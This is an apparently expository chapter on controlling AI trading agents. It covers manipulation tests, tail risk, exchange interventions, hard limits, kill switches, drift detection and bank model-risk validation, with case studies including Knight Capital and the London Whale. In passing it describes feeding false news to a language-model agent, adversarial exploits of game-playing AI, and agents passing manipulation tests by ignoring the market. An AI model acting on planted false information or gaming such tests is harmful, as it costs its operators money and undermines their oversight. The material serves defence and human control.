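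The last check concerns the information the agent relies on. For every decision, the system should record which inputs the agent used, where they came from and when they arrived. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found that most of the studies it reviewed did not keep such records. Ordinary software should enforce limits on position size and losses, so that false information given to the language model can't override them.

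The agent can also wait for a second, independent source before making a large trade. Two websites that copied the same press release count as one source. Waiting costs money when the news is true. Suppose the agent makes \$200 by acting on a true story immediately, or \$120 by waiting, and loses \$3,000 by acting on a false one. If waiting always reveals which stories are false, it is more profitable on average when more than about 2.6% of stories are false.

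Tests should mix true and false stories without labelling which are false, because an agent can pass a manipulation test by ignoring the market. Yuan, Xu and colleagues found in *TraderBench* that the cryptocurrency trading scores of seven of 12 models changed by less than one point when the test manipulated the market. They attributed this to fixed strategies that did not adapt to conditions. Such an agent may be hard to mislead, but it also won't respond to real changes.

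Passing these checks shows that one team, with a given amount of time, computing power and access, found no serious weakness in one version of the agent. If 300 independent attempts of the same kind all fail, the success rate for that kind of attempt is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence. That figure does not apply to other kinds of attack. Go players had used KataGo for years, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weakness before they trained a program to look for it.

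## Preparing for events the agent has no model of

A team trying to make an agent lose money can use only the attacks it thinks of, and a stress test covers only the conditions someone chose. Some large trading losses have come from events the trading system didn't account for, such as an oil price below zero. A firm can't test for an event nobody has thought of, but it can limit how much the agent loses when one happens.

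### Risk, uncertainty and small worlds

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. One of his examples of risk is a champagne maker whose bottles sometimes burst. Nobody can tell which bottle will burst, but the proportion that burst hardly changes, so the maker can treat breakages as an ordinary cost. Someone starting a new kind of business has no similar record of past results to use, because nobody has made the same decision in the same conditions before.

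The statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard theory of choice under uncertainty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A decision-maker lists every possible state of the world, gives each a probability, works out what each action would lead to in each state, and picks the action with the highest average value. In one of Savage's examples, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. There are two states, good and rotten. The cook can break the egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away.

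Savage's decision theory is meant for a *small world*, in which the agent can work out every outcome before acting. Two-player poker is a small world because its rules determine every possible situation, but a stock market isn't. Savage's motto for this approach was "Look before you leap", according to Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an essay by his son. The opposing proverb was "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." Savage called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world, as Binmore points out in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017).

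Nassim Taleb, a former trader, coined the term *ludic fallacy* for the mistake of treating chance in real life like chance in a game. His chapter *The Ludic Fallacy, or the Uncertainty of the Nerd* describes a casino that spent heavily to protect itself from cheats and lucky gamblers. Its worst losses came from events unrelated to gambling, including a tiger maiming the star of its main show.

### Giving the unknown a probability

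Many followers of Savage reply that people can put a number on any uncertainty. If someone would pay up to 5 cents for a ticket that pays \$1 if an exchange cancels trades this year, their probability for that event is 5%. On this view, Knight's two categories differ only in how much evidence supports the number. *Real Life Is Not a Casino* explains why Taleb no longer believes that people should express everything as a degree of credence.

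The reply works for any event that someone can describe. But suppose an agent lists only three states for tomorrow: the share price rises (50%), stays the same (10%) or falls (40%). These add up to 100%, so the agent gives a probability of zero to the exchange cancelling today's purchase. If the exchange does cancel it, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and gives the agent no new probabilities.

A Bayesian can repair this by adding a state called "something else" and giving it, say, 1%. But the agent still needs to know what it would lose in that state. If a trade earns \$100 on average in the listed states and loses $L$ in the extra one, its expected profit is

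$$0.99\times100-0.01\times L,$$

which is positive only if $L$ is below \$9,900. Past prices can't supply $L$ for an event that nobody has described. Nor can the agent use news to update the 1%, because it would have to know how likely that news was if "something else" were happening.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the probability that the next event will be of a kind not yet seen. A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good divides the number of kinds of event that have occurred exactly once by the total number of events. If a firm has logged 1,000 trading incidents and 30 of them are the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 3%. This estimate assumes that the mix of incidents stays the same, and it doesn't measure how much the new kind will cost.

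The firm has more control over $L$ than over the probability. If it could cap the loss on the trade at \$1,000 whatever happened, the trade would be worth making as long as "something else" had a probability below about 9%. The firm would then need only a rough idea of the probability. But it is hard to find a cap that holds in conditions nobody foresaw.

### When an impossible loss happens

A model can also include an event but give it far too small a probability. In August 2007, when many quant funds lost money at the same time, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Commentators estimated that such a move would happen once in 100,000 years. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how often one should occur if daily results follow a bell curve. The last column of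 the table gives the corresponding figures for Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a heavier-tailed curve that allows many more extreme days.

| Daily loss, in standard deviations | Bell curve: once in | Heavier-tailed curve: once in |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 years | 7 months |
| 5 | 14,000 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 | $5\times10^{20}$ years | 19 years |
| 25 | $1.3\times10^{135}$ years | 295 years |

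The universe is about $1.4\times10^{10}$ years old, so a bell curve effectively rules out even an 8-standard-deviation day. Dowd and colleagues conclude that the bank was either incredibly unlucky or incompetent. They dismiss heavier tails as irrelevant, arguing that the event would still be practically impossible if the decimal point moved a hundred places. This goes too far, because some heavier-tailed curves make a single 25-standard-deviation day merely rare (last column).

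Several such days in a row are harder to excuse, because the bank's model was wrong whether or not the days were independent. If they were independent, even the heavier-tailed curve would produce two in succession only about once in 22 million years. Volatile days do cluster in real markets, but in that case the bank was measuring its losses with an out-of-date standard deviation.

Taleb makes the same argument about Long-Term Capital Management in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), where he recalls two of the fund's partners describing its collapse as a 10-standard-deviation event. He calls his test "Wittgenstein's ruler" because someone who measures a table with an unreliable ruler may learn more about the ruler than about the table. Suppose a risk manager is so sure of the bell curve that she gives the heavier-tailed curve a one-in-a-million chance. A 10-standard-deviation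 day is about $3\times10^{19}$ times more likely under the heavier-tailed curve than under the bell curve, so after one such day she should favour the heavier-tailed curve by more than 20 trillion to one.

The comparison includes only two models, and both may be wrong. It still gives a firm good reason to write down, before trading starts, how large a loss would make it stop trusting its risk estimates. A loss five standard deviations from the average is enough to reject a bell curve. But a model with heavier tails still doesn't cover events of a different kind, such as a cancelled trade, which can't be measured in standard deviations.

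### Three assumptions that failed

Software built on the assumption that oil prices stay above zero failed at Interactive Brokers on 20 April 2020. That day, the May contract for US crude oil, which was due to expire the next day, settled at −\$37.63 a barrel. According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021), an order by the US futures regulator, the broker's data system rejected the negative prices as errors. Customers couldn't see these prices, enter orders below zero or sell the contracts they held. The system that normally closed accounts when their money ran out didn't receive the prices either, so it overvalued the accounts and left their positions open.

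The broker's margin system had a related flaw. To buy one type of contract, a customer normally had to put up \$8,462.50, but the system accepted the contract's full value if that was lower. This would make sense if the price could not go below zero, because a buyer could then lose no more than the purchase price. A contract covers 1,000 barrels, so a customer who bought at \$1 a barrel needed only \$1,000 and would have lost \$38,630 by the settlement. Customers lost more than \$82.57 million in all. Interactive Brokers compensated them and paid a penalty of \$1.75 million.

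**An exchange can cancel completed trades.** The price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange (LME) more than tripled between Friday 4 and Tuesday 8 March 2022. It reached \$101,365 a tonne at 6:08 on the Tuesday morning, according to the *Final Notice* (2025) in which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined the exchange £9.2 million. The LME halted trading at 8:15 and later cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight. At \$80,000 a tonne, its members would have owed about \$20 billion in additional deposits, and several would probably have defaulted.

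Fountain Court's *Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of claims for nickel trading losses* (2024) puts the cancelled nickel trades at about \$12 billion. The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange* reports that the hedge fund Elliott told the High Court it had lost \$456 million in profits, and that the trading firm Jane Street said it had lost about \$15 million.

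An exchange can make a safe trade dangerous by cancelling one side of it. Suppose an agent buys 100 tonnes of nickel elsewhere at \$75,000 a tonne and sells it on the LME at \$80,000, for an apparently certain profit of \$500,000. If the LME cancels the sale, the agent still owns the nickel. If the price then falls to \$45,000, the agent has lost \$3 million.

**An exchange can close a winning position before its owner chooses to.** Cryptocurrency traders make heavy use of *perpetual futures*, contracts that track a coin's price and never expire. Suppose a trader with \$10 holds \$100 of these contracts and the price falls by 15%. The trader has lost \$15, \$5 more than the account contains, and traders on the other side are owed the full \$15. The exchange tries to sell the position before the money runs out and keeps an insurance fund for any shortfall. If the fund is empty, the exchange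 uses *auto-deleveraging*, which closes some of the winners' positions at a price that makes them give up the missing \$5.

On 10 October 2025 several exchanges did this during a sudden crash. No regulator seems to have published a detailed record, but Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues (2026), in *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning*, used public data to reconstruct events on one exchange, Hyperliquid. In 11 minutes Hyperliquid liquidated \$2.1 billion of positions and went through about 16 rounds of forced closure. They estimate that it took \$45.0 million to \$51.7 million more from winning traders than it needed to, though this estimate depends on their assumptions about the prices at which it could otherwise have closed the losing positions.

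Traders who thought they had no exposure may have suffered the most. Suppose an agent with \$250,000 of capital owns \$1 million of bitcoin, partly bought with borrowed money, and has sold \$1 million of bitcoin futures. The price falls by 10%, and the gain on the futures cancels the loss on the coins. The exchange then closes the futures. If bitcoin drops by another 15%, the agent loses \$135,000, more than half its capital. The exchange BitMEX reported that this had happened to firms with balanced positions, according to The Defiant.

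An agent can reduce the risk that an exchange will close its winning positions, but can't remove it. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) cites an estimate that 95% of trading in perpetual futures takes place on exchanges that use a ranking, often based on profit and leverage, to decide which winning positions to close first. Lower leverage usually moves an account down the ranking, but *Autodeleveraging* (2025) notes that exchanges have closed the positions of very profitable traders who had little leverage.

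At least some people knew beforehand that each of these events was possible. The exchange operator CME had published notices about negative oil prices on 3, 8 and 15 April 2020, and Interactive Brokers was already testing changes to its software. The Court of Appeal ruled that the law required the LME to have the power to cancel trades, according to City AM's *Elliott’s appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed*. BitMEX had used auto-deleveraging as early as March 2017, and the BIS, an organisation of central banks, found that some crypto platforms reserve the right to use it.

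A developer should read the rules and contracts, and list everything that the exchange, clearing house, broker and lenders can do to the agent's orders, positions and cash. Each item can become a test in the simulator. For example, the developer can cancel the last day's trades, close one side of a hedge or double the required deposit, then see what the agent does. The list won't be complete. Regulators and researchers write about events after they understand them, so published cases probably make surprises look easier to foresee than they are.

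### Limits that need no forecast

A hard limit blocks an action whatever the reason for it, so it can work even when nobody anticipated the cause. An account with \$25,000 might have these:

| Limit | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Order size | \$5,000 | The agent sends many small orders |
| Orders per minute | 20 | Each order is a bad one |
| Position in one share | \$10,000 | Several shares fall together |
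| Total of purchases and short sales | \$37,500 | Prices move further than anyone expected |
| Loss in one day | \$1,000, then no new positions | Existing positions keep losing money |

The position limits should count unfilled orders. Otherwise, an agent can stay within its limits while placing orders that would exceed them several times over if filled.

A trading failure at Knight Capital, a US broker, shows what can happen without effective limits. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to 2003, when the firm stopped using an old trading function but left the code on its servers. That code counted the shares already bought or sold to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function.

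In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work. The new software used a signal that had once switched on the old function, so when customers' orders arrived on 1 August, the eighth server started that function. It could no longer tell when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending more orders into the market. Before trading opened, the firm's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them.

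While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. The old code then ran on those too. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It ended up with \$3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and \$3.15 billion of unwanted short sales, and lost over \$460 million.

The account where these positions built up had a limit of \$2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to the system that sent orders. At that morning's average pace, the firm would have reached \$2 million in less than a second. Staff had to notice problems themselves on the firm's main monitoring screen, which did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

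The US market-access rule, Rule 15c3-5, already required brokers to have controls that block mistaken orders, duplicate orders, and orders above preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. Knight paid \$12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

A trained agent's orders pass through the same kind of ordinary software that failed at Knight, though Knight's failure is not evidence of how often trained agents malfunction. Knight had also lost nearly \$7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. The firm fixed that problem without checking whether it could stop mistaken orders from other causes. A limit on total positions would have applied to both incidents.

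Limits must also stay in place when people press to remove them. The LME had *price bands*, which rejected trades too far from recent prices. When nickel reached its band on 7 March 2022, staff in Hong Kong widened the band from \$2,350 to \$6,000. At 4:49 the next morning they switched the bands off, because traders were complaining that genuine orders could not get through. The price rose from \$60,000 to \$101,365 in the next 79 minutes. The FCA found that senior managers didn't learn of this until about a day later.

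Limits are most likely to block reasonable-looking trades when conditions are unusual, so the people who want those trades should not be able to raise the limits alone. A second person with the authority to refuse should approve any increase, and the system should record it. Both the limits and the shutdown switch should be outside the agent's control.

### The limit of a stop-loss

A *stop-loss* is an order to sell when the price falls to a chosen level. The broker starts trying to sell at that level, but the seller may get a lower price. If the price drops from \$100 to \$75 with no trades in between, a stop at \$98 sells at about \$75.

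The loss as a share of the account's own money is the leverage multiplied by the fall in price:

| Leverage | Loss with a 2% stop that works | Loss after a 25% gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 25% |
| 2 | 4% | 50% |
| 5 | 10% | 125% |
| 10 | 20% | 250% |

At five times leverage, an account with \$25,000 holds \$125,000 of shares. The stop should limit the loss to \$2,500, but the price gap costs \$31,250, so the owner loses the full \$25,000 and owes the broker another \$6,250. Seward & Kissel's *Gone in 60 Seconds* warns that there might have been no buyers at all during the crypto crash of October 2025.

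It is safer to set leverage by the size of the price gap the account has to survive. An owner who can accept losing half the account in a 25% gap can use leverage of at most 0.50/0.25, or two. For a 50% gap the maximum is one. Someone still has to choose the size of the gap, so this limit depends partly on a forecast.

Short sales need a tighter limit, because a price can rise by more than 100%. Nickel rose by almost 240% between the Monday morning and its peak on Tuesday. A trader with a short position worth half of their capital would have been down by about 120% of that capital at the peak. In the oil case, even a buyer who borrowed nothing could lose more than the purchase price.

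An agent can buy a *put option*, the right to sell at a fixed price. If a stock falls from \$100 to \$75, an agent with an option to sell at \$95 loses \$5 a share plus the price of the option, however suddenly the fall happens. The protection costs money every month, and it fails if the seller can't pay or the exchange cancels the contract.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

An *out-of-distribution detector* measures how far the agent's current inputs are from its training data. A simple version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how inputs usually move together. For two shares whose daily returns have a correlation of $\rho$, the squared distance is

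$$d^2=\frac{a^2-2\rho ab+b^2}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two returns in standard deviations from their averages. Suppose the correlation is 0.9. If both shares rise by two standard deviations, $d^2$ is about 4, which is fairly ordinary. If one rises by two and the other falls by two, $d^2$ is 80, although neither movement is unusual by itself. Other detectors train several copies of a model and raise an alarm when their predictions disagree.

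False alarms are a problem because real novelty is rare. Suppose conditions are truly new on one day in a thousand, and a detector raises an alarm on 90% of those days and 1% of ordinary ones. Only about one alarm in 12 will be real. The detector would raise fewer than three alarms a year, so the agent could reasonably halve its positions for a day after each one. If the detector ran every minute with the same error rate, it would raise about four false alarms a day, and staff would soon ignore it.

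A detector can only respond to what it measures. Nickel's price moved abnormally for a day before the LME cancelled any trades, so a detector watching prices could have made an agent reduce its positions in time. It would not have warned the agent that the exchange might reverse a completed sale. In the crypto crash, an agent would have had only minutes to act. There is little public evidence on how much money these detectors save in live trading, so a developer should test one on crises excluded from its training data before relying on it.

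The system's response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm. Interactive Brokers' data system detected that negative oil prices were unusual but discarded them, and other parts of the system carried on without them. When an agent receives a price that its software classifies as impossible, it should stop opening positions and alert a person, who can check the price against another source.

### When shutting down does harm

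If an agent is sending orders by mistake, as Knight's server was, the firm should cut it off at once. But closing everything may be the worst response when the agent is working properly in a violent market. Suppose it owns \$100,000 of one stock and has sold short \$95,000 of a similar one. A shutdown program that closes the largest position first leaves a \$95,000 bet that prices will fall. If both stocks then rise by 5%, the account loses \$4,750, whereas keeping both positions would have gained \$250.

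Schlegel and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules*, point out that forced closures by an exchange can remove a trader's hedge in this way during a crisis. They replayed the Hyperliquid closures in 18 markets under various other rules. Many of these rules spread the cuts more evenly and left less risk afterwards, so the choice of rule can matter a great deal. A firm has more freedom than an exchange when it writes its own shutdown rules, because it knows which of its positions hedge each other.

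Shutdowns can also hurt the rest of the market. A market maker that stops quoting protects itself but leaves fewer buyers for everyone else. According to The Defiant, BitMEX reported that market makers withdrew so much after the October crash that order books became the thinnest since 2022. Selling also costs more at such times because market impact rises with volatility.

A shutdown switch needs more than one setting. The mildest blocks any order that would increase the agent's exposure but lets the agent reduce its positions. A stronger one cancels all open orders and takes control away from the agent. Closing positions should be a separate decision, and a simple program should carry it out, closing both sides of a hedge together in small steps. The firm should choose in advance who can use each setting and who can restart the agent.

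The firm also needs another way to reach the market in case its broker's system fails. A customer of Interactive Brokers who couldn't sell an oil contract on 20 April 2020 could have offset it by selling the same contract through a different broker, but only if the customer already had an account there with enough money to cover the deposit.

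## Independent validation under bank model-risk guidance

The people who build an agent usually also test it, and they want it to pass. Banks have long had the same problem with the models they use to price loans, value trades and measure risk. *Model risk* is the risk of loss from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. In April 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued SR 11-7, guidance on managing this risk. On 17 April 2026 they and a third regulator replaced it with SR 26-2, which gives banks more freedom and leaves out some kinds of AI. SR 11-7 is still the more detailed checklist for deciding whether an agent may trade.

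### What regulators asked for in 2011

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) attributes model risk mainly to errors in a model and to the use of a sound model for the wrong job. As an example of misuse, an agent trained on the shares of large companies may trade them well but lose money on shares that trade only a few times an hour.

Under the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), developers were to write down a model's purpose first, then justify their data and methods. Banks were also to test models in conditions outside the range of ordinary expectations and use extreme inputs to find where they stop working.

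Other people then had to validate the model, generally staff who had not built it, did not use it and had no stake in the result. They were to assess its *conceptual soundness*, meaning whether its design and supporting evidence make sense. *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with what happened. *Ongoing monitoring* checks that the model still works as products and markets change, and that nobody has started using it for another purpose. The regulators told banks to review every model at least once a year.

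All of this depended on *effective challenge*, which the Federal Reserve defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can get the model changed. It requires incentives, competence and influence. Validators have a weak incentive to find fault if their bonuses depend on the trading desk's profits. They may not know where to look if they have never worked with reinforcement learning, and they have no influence if the head of trading can ignore their reports.

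Traders also challenge models, but they do so selectively. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that users are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and may wrongly conclude that model risk is low because results have been good. A trading desk will complain about a simulator that makes its agent look bad, but has little reason to object if the simulator fills every order at the best price.

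### What changed in 2026

The law firm Davis Polk writes that many people had found the 2011 guidance too prescriptive and unclear in important places. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the main elements of validation, but changes much of the guidance around them.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All that the issuing agencies supervised, in proportion to size and use of models | Mainly those with more than \$30 billion in assets |
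| Definition of a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates | A complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to do so |
| Left out | Qualitative methods, though these still needed controls | Simple arithmetic, rule-based software with no such theory behind it, and generative and agentic AI |
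| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how often it changes |
| Who validates | Generally people with no stake in the result | Rigour matters more than where the validators sit in the organisation |

The \$30 billion figure is a guide, so a smaller bank may still fall within the guidance if it relies heavily on complex models or does business that community banks usually don't.

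Neither version was a law. The regulators wrote the 2011 guidance for supervisors to use in assessing banks, but in the 2026 version they promise not to criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They could therefore still act against a bank that lets an unchecked agent lose a large sum.

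The 2026 definition leaves out rule-based software, including some of the most dangerous parts of a trading system. The order router that failed at Knight Capital did not estimate anything, so it probably would not have counted as a model. Such software needs separate testing.

Britain's rules are broader. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, published *Model Risk Management Principles for Banks* (SS1/23) in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage from weak models. A named senior manager must take responsibility for the whole framework.

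SS1/23 also counts methods with qualitative output as models, so an instruction such as "sell now" fits its definition more easily than the US one. The UK regulator asks banks to consider similar controls for important rule-based algorithms, and it does not exclude generative or agentic AI. It also expects banks to follow its principles, whereas US regulators promise not to criticize banks for departing from theirs.

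### Whether a trading agent counts as a model

A footnote in the 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are too new and changing too quickly. The guidance still covers other AI models, but the footnote does not define "agentic". No regulator seems to have ruled on reinforcement-learning traders, so whether the guidance covers them is a matter of interpretation.

On one reading, the guidance covers the agent. People mostly use "agentic AI" for systems built on language models that plan tasks and use software tools. A small neural network that decides how many shares to sell each minute is closer to a conventional statistical model. It estimates the value of each possible action from market data, and its output is a quantity, the number of shares to sell.

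On the other reading, the network would fall outside the guidance, as would language-model agents, because it sends orders without a person's approval and its purpose is to make decisions rather than give someone else an estimate.

The first reading seems better for a narrow agent that only splits up orders, and the second for one that reads news, picks investments and uses tools. A bank can also divide a mixed system into parts. The volatility forecast is clearly a model under the guidance, the language model is clearly outside it, and only the policy that chooses trades is in doubt. Classifying an agent as "agentic" takes it outside the guidance but gives the bank no less reason to test it, because the Federal Reserve still expects banks to choose suitable controls for excluded systems.

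The OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a document on the excluded systems, on 4 November 2026. The OCC describes it as a framework to help bank examiners evaluate how banks use "super intelligence". The OCC adopted that term from an executive order and applies it to the technologies that US law already called artificial intelligence, including AI in ordinary use today. OCC staff wrote the framework with AI assistance, and a person reviewed and approved it.

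The framework doesn't bind banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. But it gives a good idea of what an examiner may ask.

The OCC suggests classifying systems by how much harm they could do, how much authority they have and how closely people supervise them. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. By that standard, a trading agent would rank as high-risk even if its neural network were small.

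*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that some established model-risk principles may be useful. Banks may need to adapt the frequency and independence of reviews to systems that change often, give different answers to the same input or depend on an outside supplier. The range and rigour of testing may depend on how much is at stake. The OCC framework covers market activities, but none of its 16 components is specifically about trading, so it offers no standard for market impact or simulator quality.

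More detailed guidance may follow. In April 2026, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that the agencies would soon ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including agentic AI. They do not appear to have done so by early December.

Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have been questioning banks about their use of advanced AI. According to their sources, the questions include whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems.

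### The London Whale

Trading losses at JPMorgan Chase severely tested the 2011 guidance within a year. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the chance that companies will default. The positions grew so large that other traders nicknamed the London trader behind them the London Whale. The positions lost at least \$6.2 billion in 2012.

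The office measured its risk by *value at risk* (VaR), here the loss that it should exceed on only one day in 20. In January 2012 its VaR was above its limit and had helped push the whole bank above a separate limit. Its analysts thought the existing VaR model was too cautious, and they had a replacement. According to the Senate findings quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), the bank hurriedly adopted the new model while both limits were still exceeded. It also should have obtained the OCC's approval but didn't.

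The new model cut the office's VaR by about half, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations report *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The lower figure put the office back under its limit and let it take more risk.

JPMorgan's later internal investigation found that staff ran the model by copying figures by hand between spreadsheets. One formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. For a rise from 100 to 110, it would give 4.8% (10/210) instead of 9.5% (10/105). The error halved the measured volatility wherever it occurred. The investigators could not establish how much it had lowered VaR overall, and part of the fall in VaR was intentional, since the office had wanted a less cautious model.

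GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reports that the bank's investigators blamed operational errors in the new model for hiding the losses. But the old model would not have predicted them either. JPMorgan first reported an average VaR of \$67 million for the office in the first quarter of 2012. In May it went back to the old model and revised the figure to \$129 million. If daily results followed a bell curve, these figures would imply yearly standard deviations of about \$650 million and \$1.2 billion. The \$6.2 billion loss was almost ten times the first and about five times the second.

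This comparison is rough because the positions were changing during the quarter. Still, correcting the formula would not have been enough. Both models estimated risk from past price movements, and the office's positions were so large that it could hardly sell them without moving prices against itself.

The bank had other warnings. By 17 April the office had been over another of its risk limits for 71 days and was exceeding it by 1,074%, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. The Senate investigators found that the bank largely ignored such breaches or ended them by raising the limit.

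A model review group outside JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office approved the office's new VaR model. So the bank had the independent reviewers that the guidance called for, but they did not provide effective challenge. The office had supplied the model, needed a lower VaR number and wanted a quick decision. The reviewers accepted limited backtesting and a process that relied on manual copying. Anyone who had recalculated a few volatilities from the original prices would probably have found the wrong formula. The bank admitted in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that its scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio.

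The episode is a reason for caution about one provision of the 2026 guidance. The provision allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, as long as the bank pays more attention to the model's limitations and considers extra controls. The Chief Investment Office had such a need in January 2012 because it was over its limit. A bank can nearly always wait for validation to finish before using an agent meant to raise profits.

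A single failure can't show how well validation works in general. Banks rarely announce the bad models their reviewers stopped, so outsiders can't compare validation's successes with its failures.

### Reviewing an execution agent

Suppose a bank has used a simulator to train an *execution agent*, a program that decides when and how to carry out customers' large share orders. In the simulator, the agent's sales cost 6 basis points on average, compared with 8 for the bank's existing method, which sells at an even pace through the day. On \$10 billion of orders a year, the 2-basis-point difference would save \$2 million. Validators could divide their work as follows.

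| Element | Question | Evidence to demand | Finding that would block approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Does the training match the intended use? | Permitted shares, order sizes and hours; a log of every version trained | The bank plans to trade small companies' shares, but the agent trained only on large ones |
| Conceptual soundness | Where does the saving come from? | Results after retraining, in a second simulator and against a simple rule | The saving disappears when simulated traders react to the agent |
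| Outcomes analysis | Do simulated costs match real ones? | Simulated and actual costs for past orders, separated by trading style | The simulator's error is larger than the saving |
| Monitoring | Who would notice a decline, and how soon? | Limits on acceptable performance, fixed before launch, and a named person on duty | The agent retrains every week and nobody checks the new version |
| Effective challenge | Can the validators stop the launch? | Changes they have forced on earlier models; who sets their pay and deadlines | The head of trading can overrule them |

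The validators should retrain the agent themselves. Suppose five runs that differ only in their random starting settings save 2.0, 0.3, −1.1, 1.7 and 0.4 basis points. The average is about 0.7, but the developers had reported the best run. Such varied results make the training procedure too unreliable to approve, particularly if the bank plans to retrain the agent every month.

The theory behind a neural network is hard to judge because its developers did not write down the rule it follows. The Federal Reserve accepts other evidence in such cases, including comparisons with other models. The validators might compare the network with a simple rule, such as selling faster when the spread is narrow, and find that the rule saves 1.8 of the 2 basis points. The bank could then use the simple rule, which is much easier to check, and give up only \$200,000 a year.

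For the outcomes analysis, the validators run completed orders from the bank's human traders through the simulator. They separate orders that traders mostly filled immediately, at the best available price, from orders where traders mostly posted an offer and waited for a buyer. The results might look like this.

| How the traders sold | Simulated cost | Actual cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly at once | 8 | 9 | 1 |
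| Mostly by waiting | 6 | 10 | 4 |

The existing method mostly sells at once, while the agent has learned to wait. After correcting for these errors, the existing method costs 9 basis points and the agent costs 10. The projected saving of \$2 million a year becomes an extra cost of \$1 million. An average over all orders would have shown only that the simulator was about 2.5 basis points too optimistic, and the developers could have replied that the error affects both methods equally.

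With 2,500 orders in each group and a standard deviation of 20 basis points, the standard error of each average is 0.4 basis points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between them. But the traders may have chosen to wait when a share was hard to sell. The validators should compare orders of similar size in similar shares before they attribute the difference to the simulator.

Validators must also check that the trading system is running the agent they tested. They could record a day of live inputs, run the approved version on them separately, and compare its orders with those the live system sent. A difference might come from a price feed in pence instead of pounds, or from an old version left on one server. JPMorgan's formula error and Knight's missed server were ordinary faults like these.

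If the agent includes a supplier's simulator or language model, the supplier may refuse to hand over the code or training data. The bank remains responsible for checking that component. It can still test how the component behaves, and it can require the supplier by contract to announce every change.

Validators can also approve an agent with restrictions. They might permit it to trade only large companies' shares, in orders below 1% of daily volume, and add 4 basis points to every cost estimate for orders that wait. The restrictions belong in the software that passes orders to the market, where Knight's position limit was missing.

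### Objections to the process

Periodic reviews are too slow for agents that keep learning. An agent that retrains weekly goes through 52 versions between annual reviews. If each version independently has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is 41%. A failure as fast as Knight Capital's would end long before the next review.

Monitoring only partly fills the gaps between reviews because it often detects a fault after it has cost money, so fast failures need automatic limits. It would also be better to validate the retraining procedure itself and require each new version to pass a fixed set of automatic tests before it trades. Any change beyond agreed bounds, such as a new input or a much larger share of waiting orders, would need a fresh review by people. The 2026 guidance allows this approach because it ties the frequency of validation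 to the frequency of change.

Validators may test an agent on the same history that trained it. Suppose the developers' tests have a 30% chance of missing a certain fault, and so do the validators'. If the two sets of tests are independent, the chance that both miss it is 9%. If the validators repeat the developers' tests on the same data, the chance is still 30%. Validators therefore need methods that are independent of the developers' too, such as a simulator with different weaknesses, data from another market or an adversary of their own.

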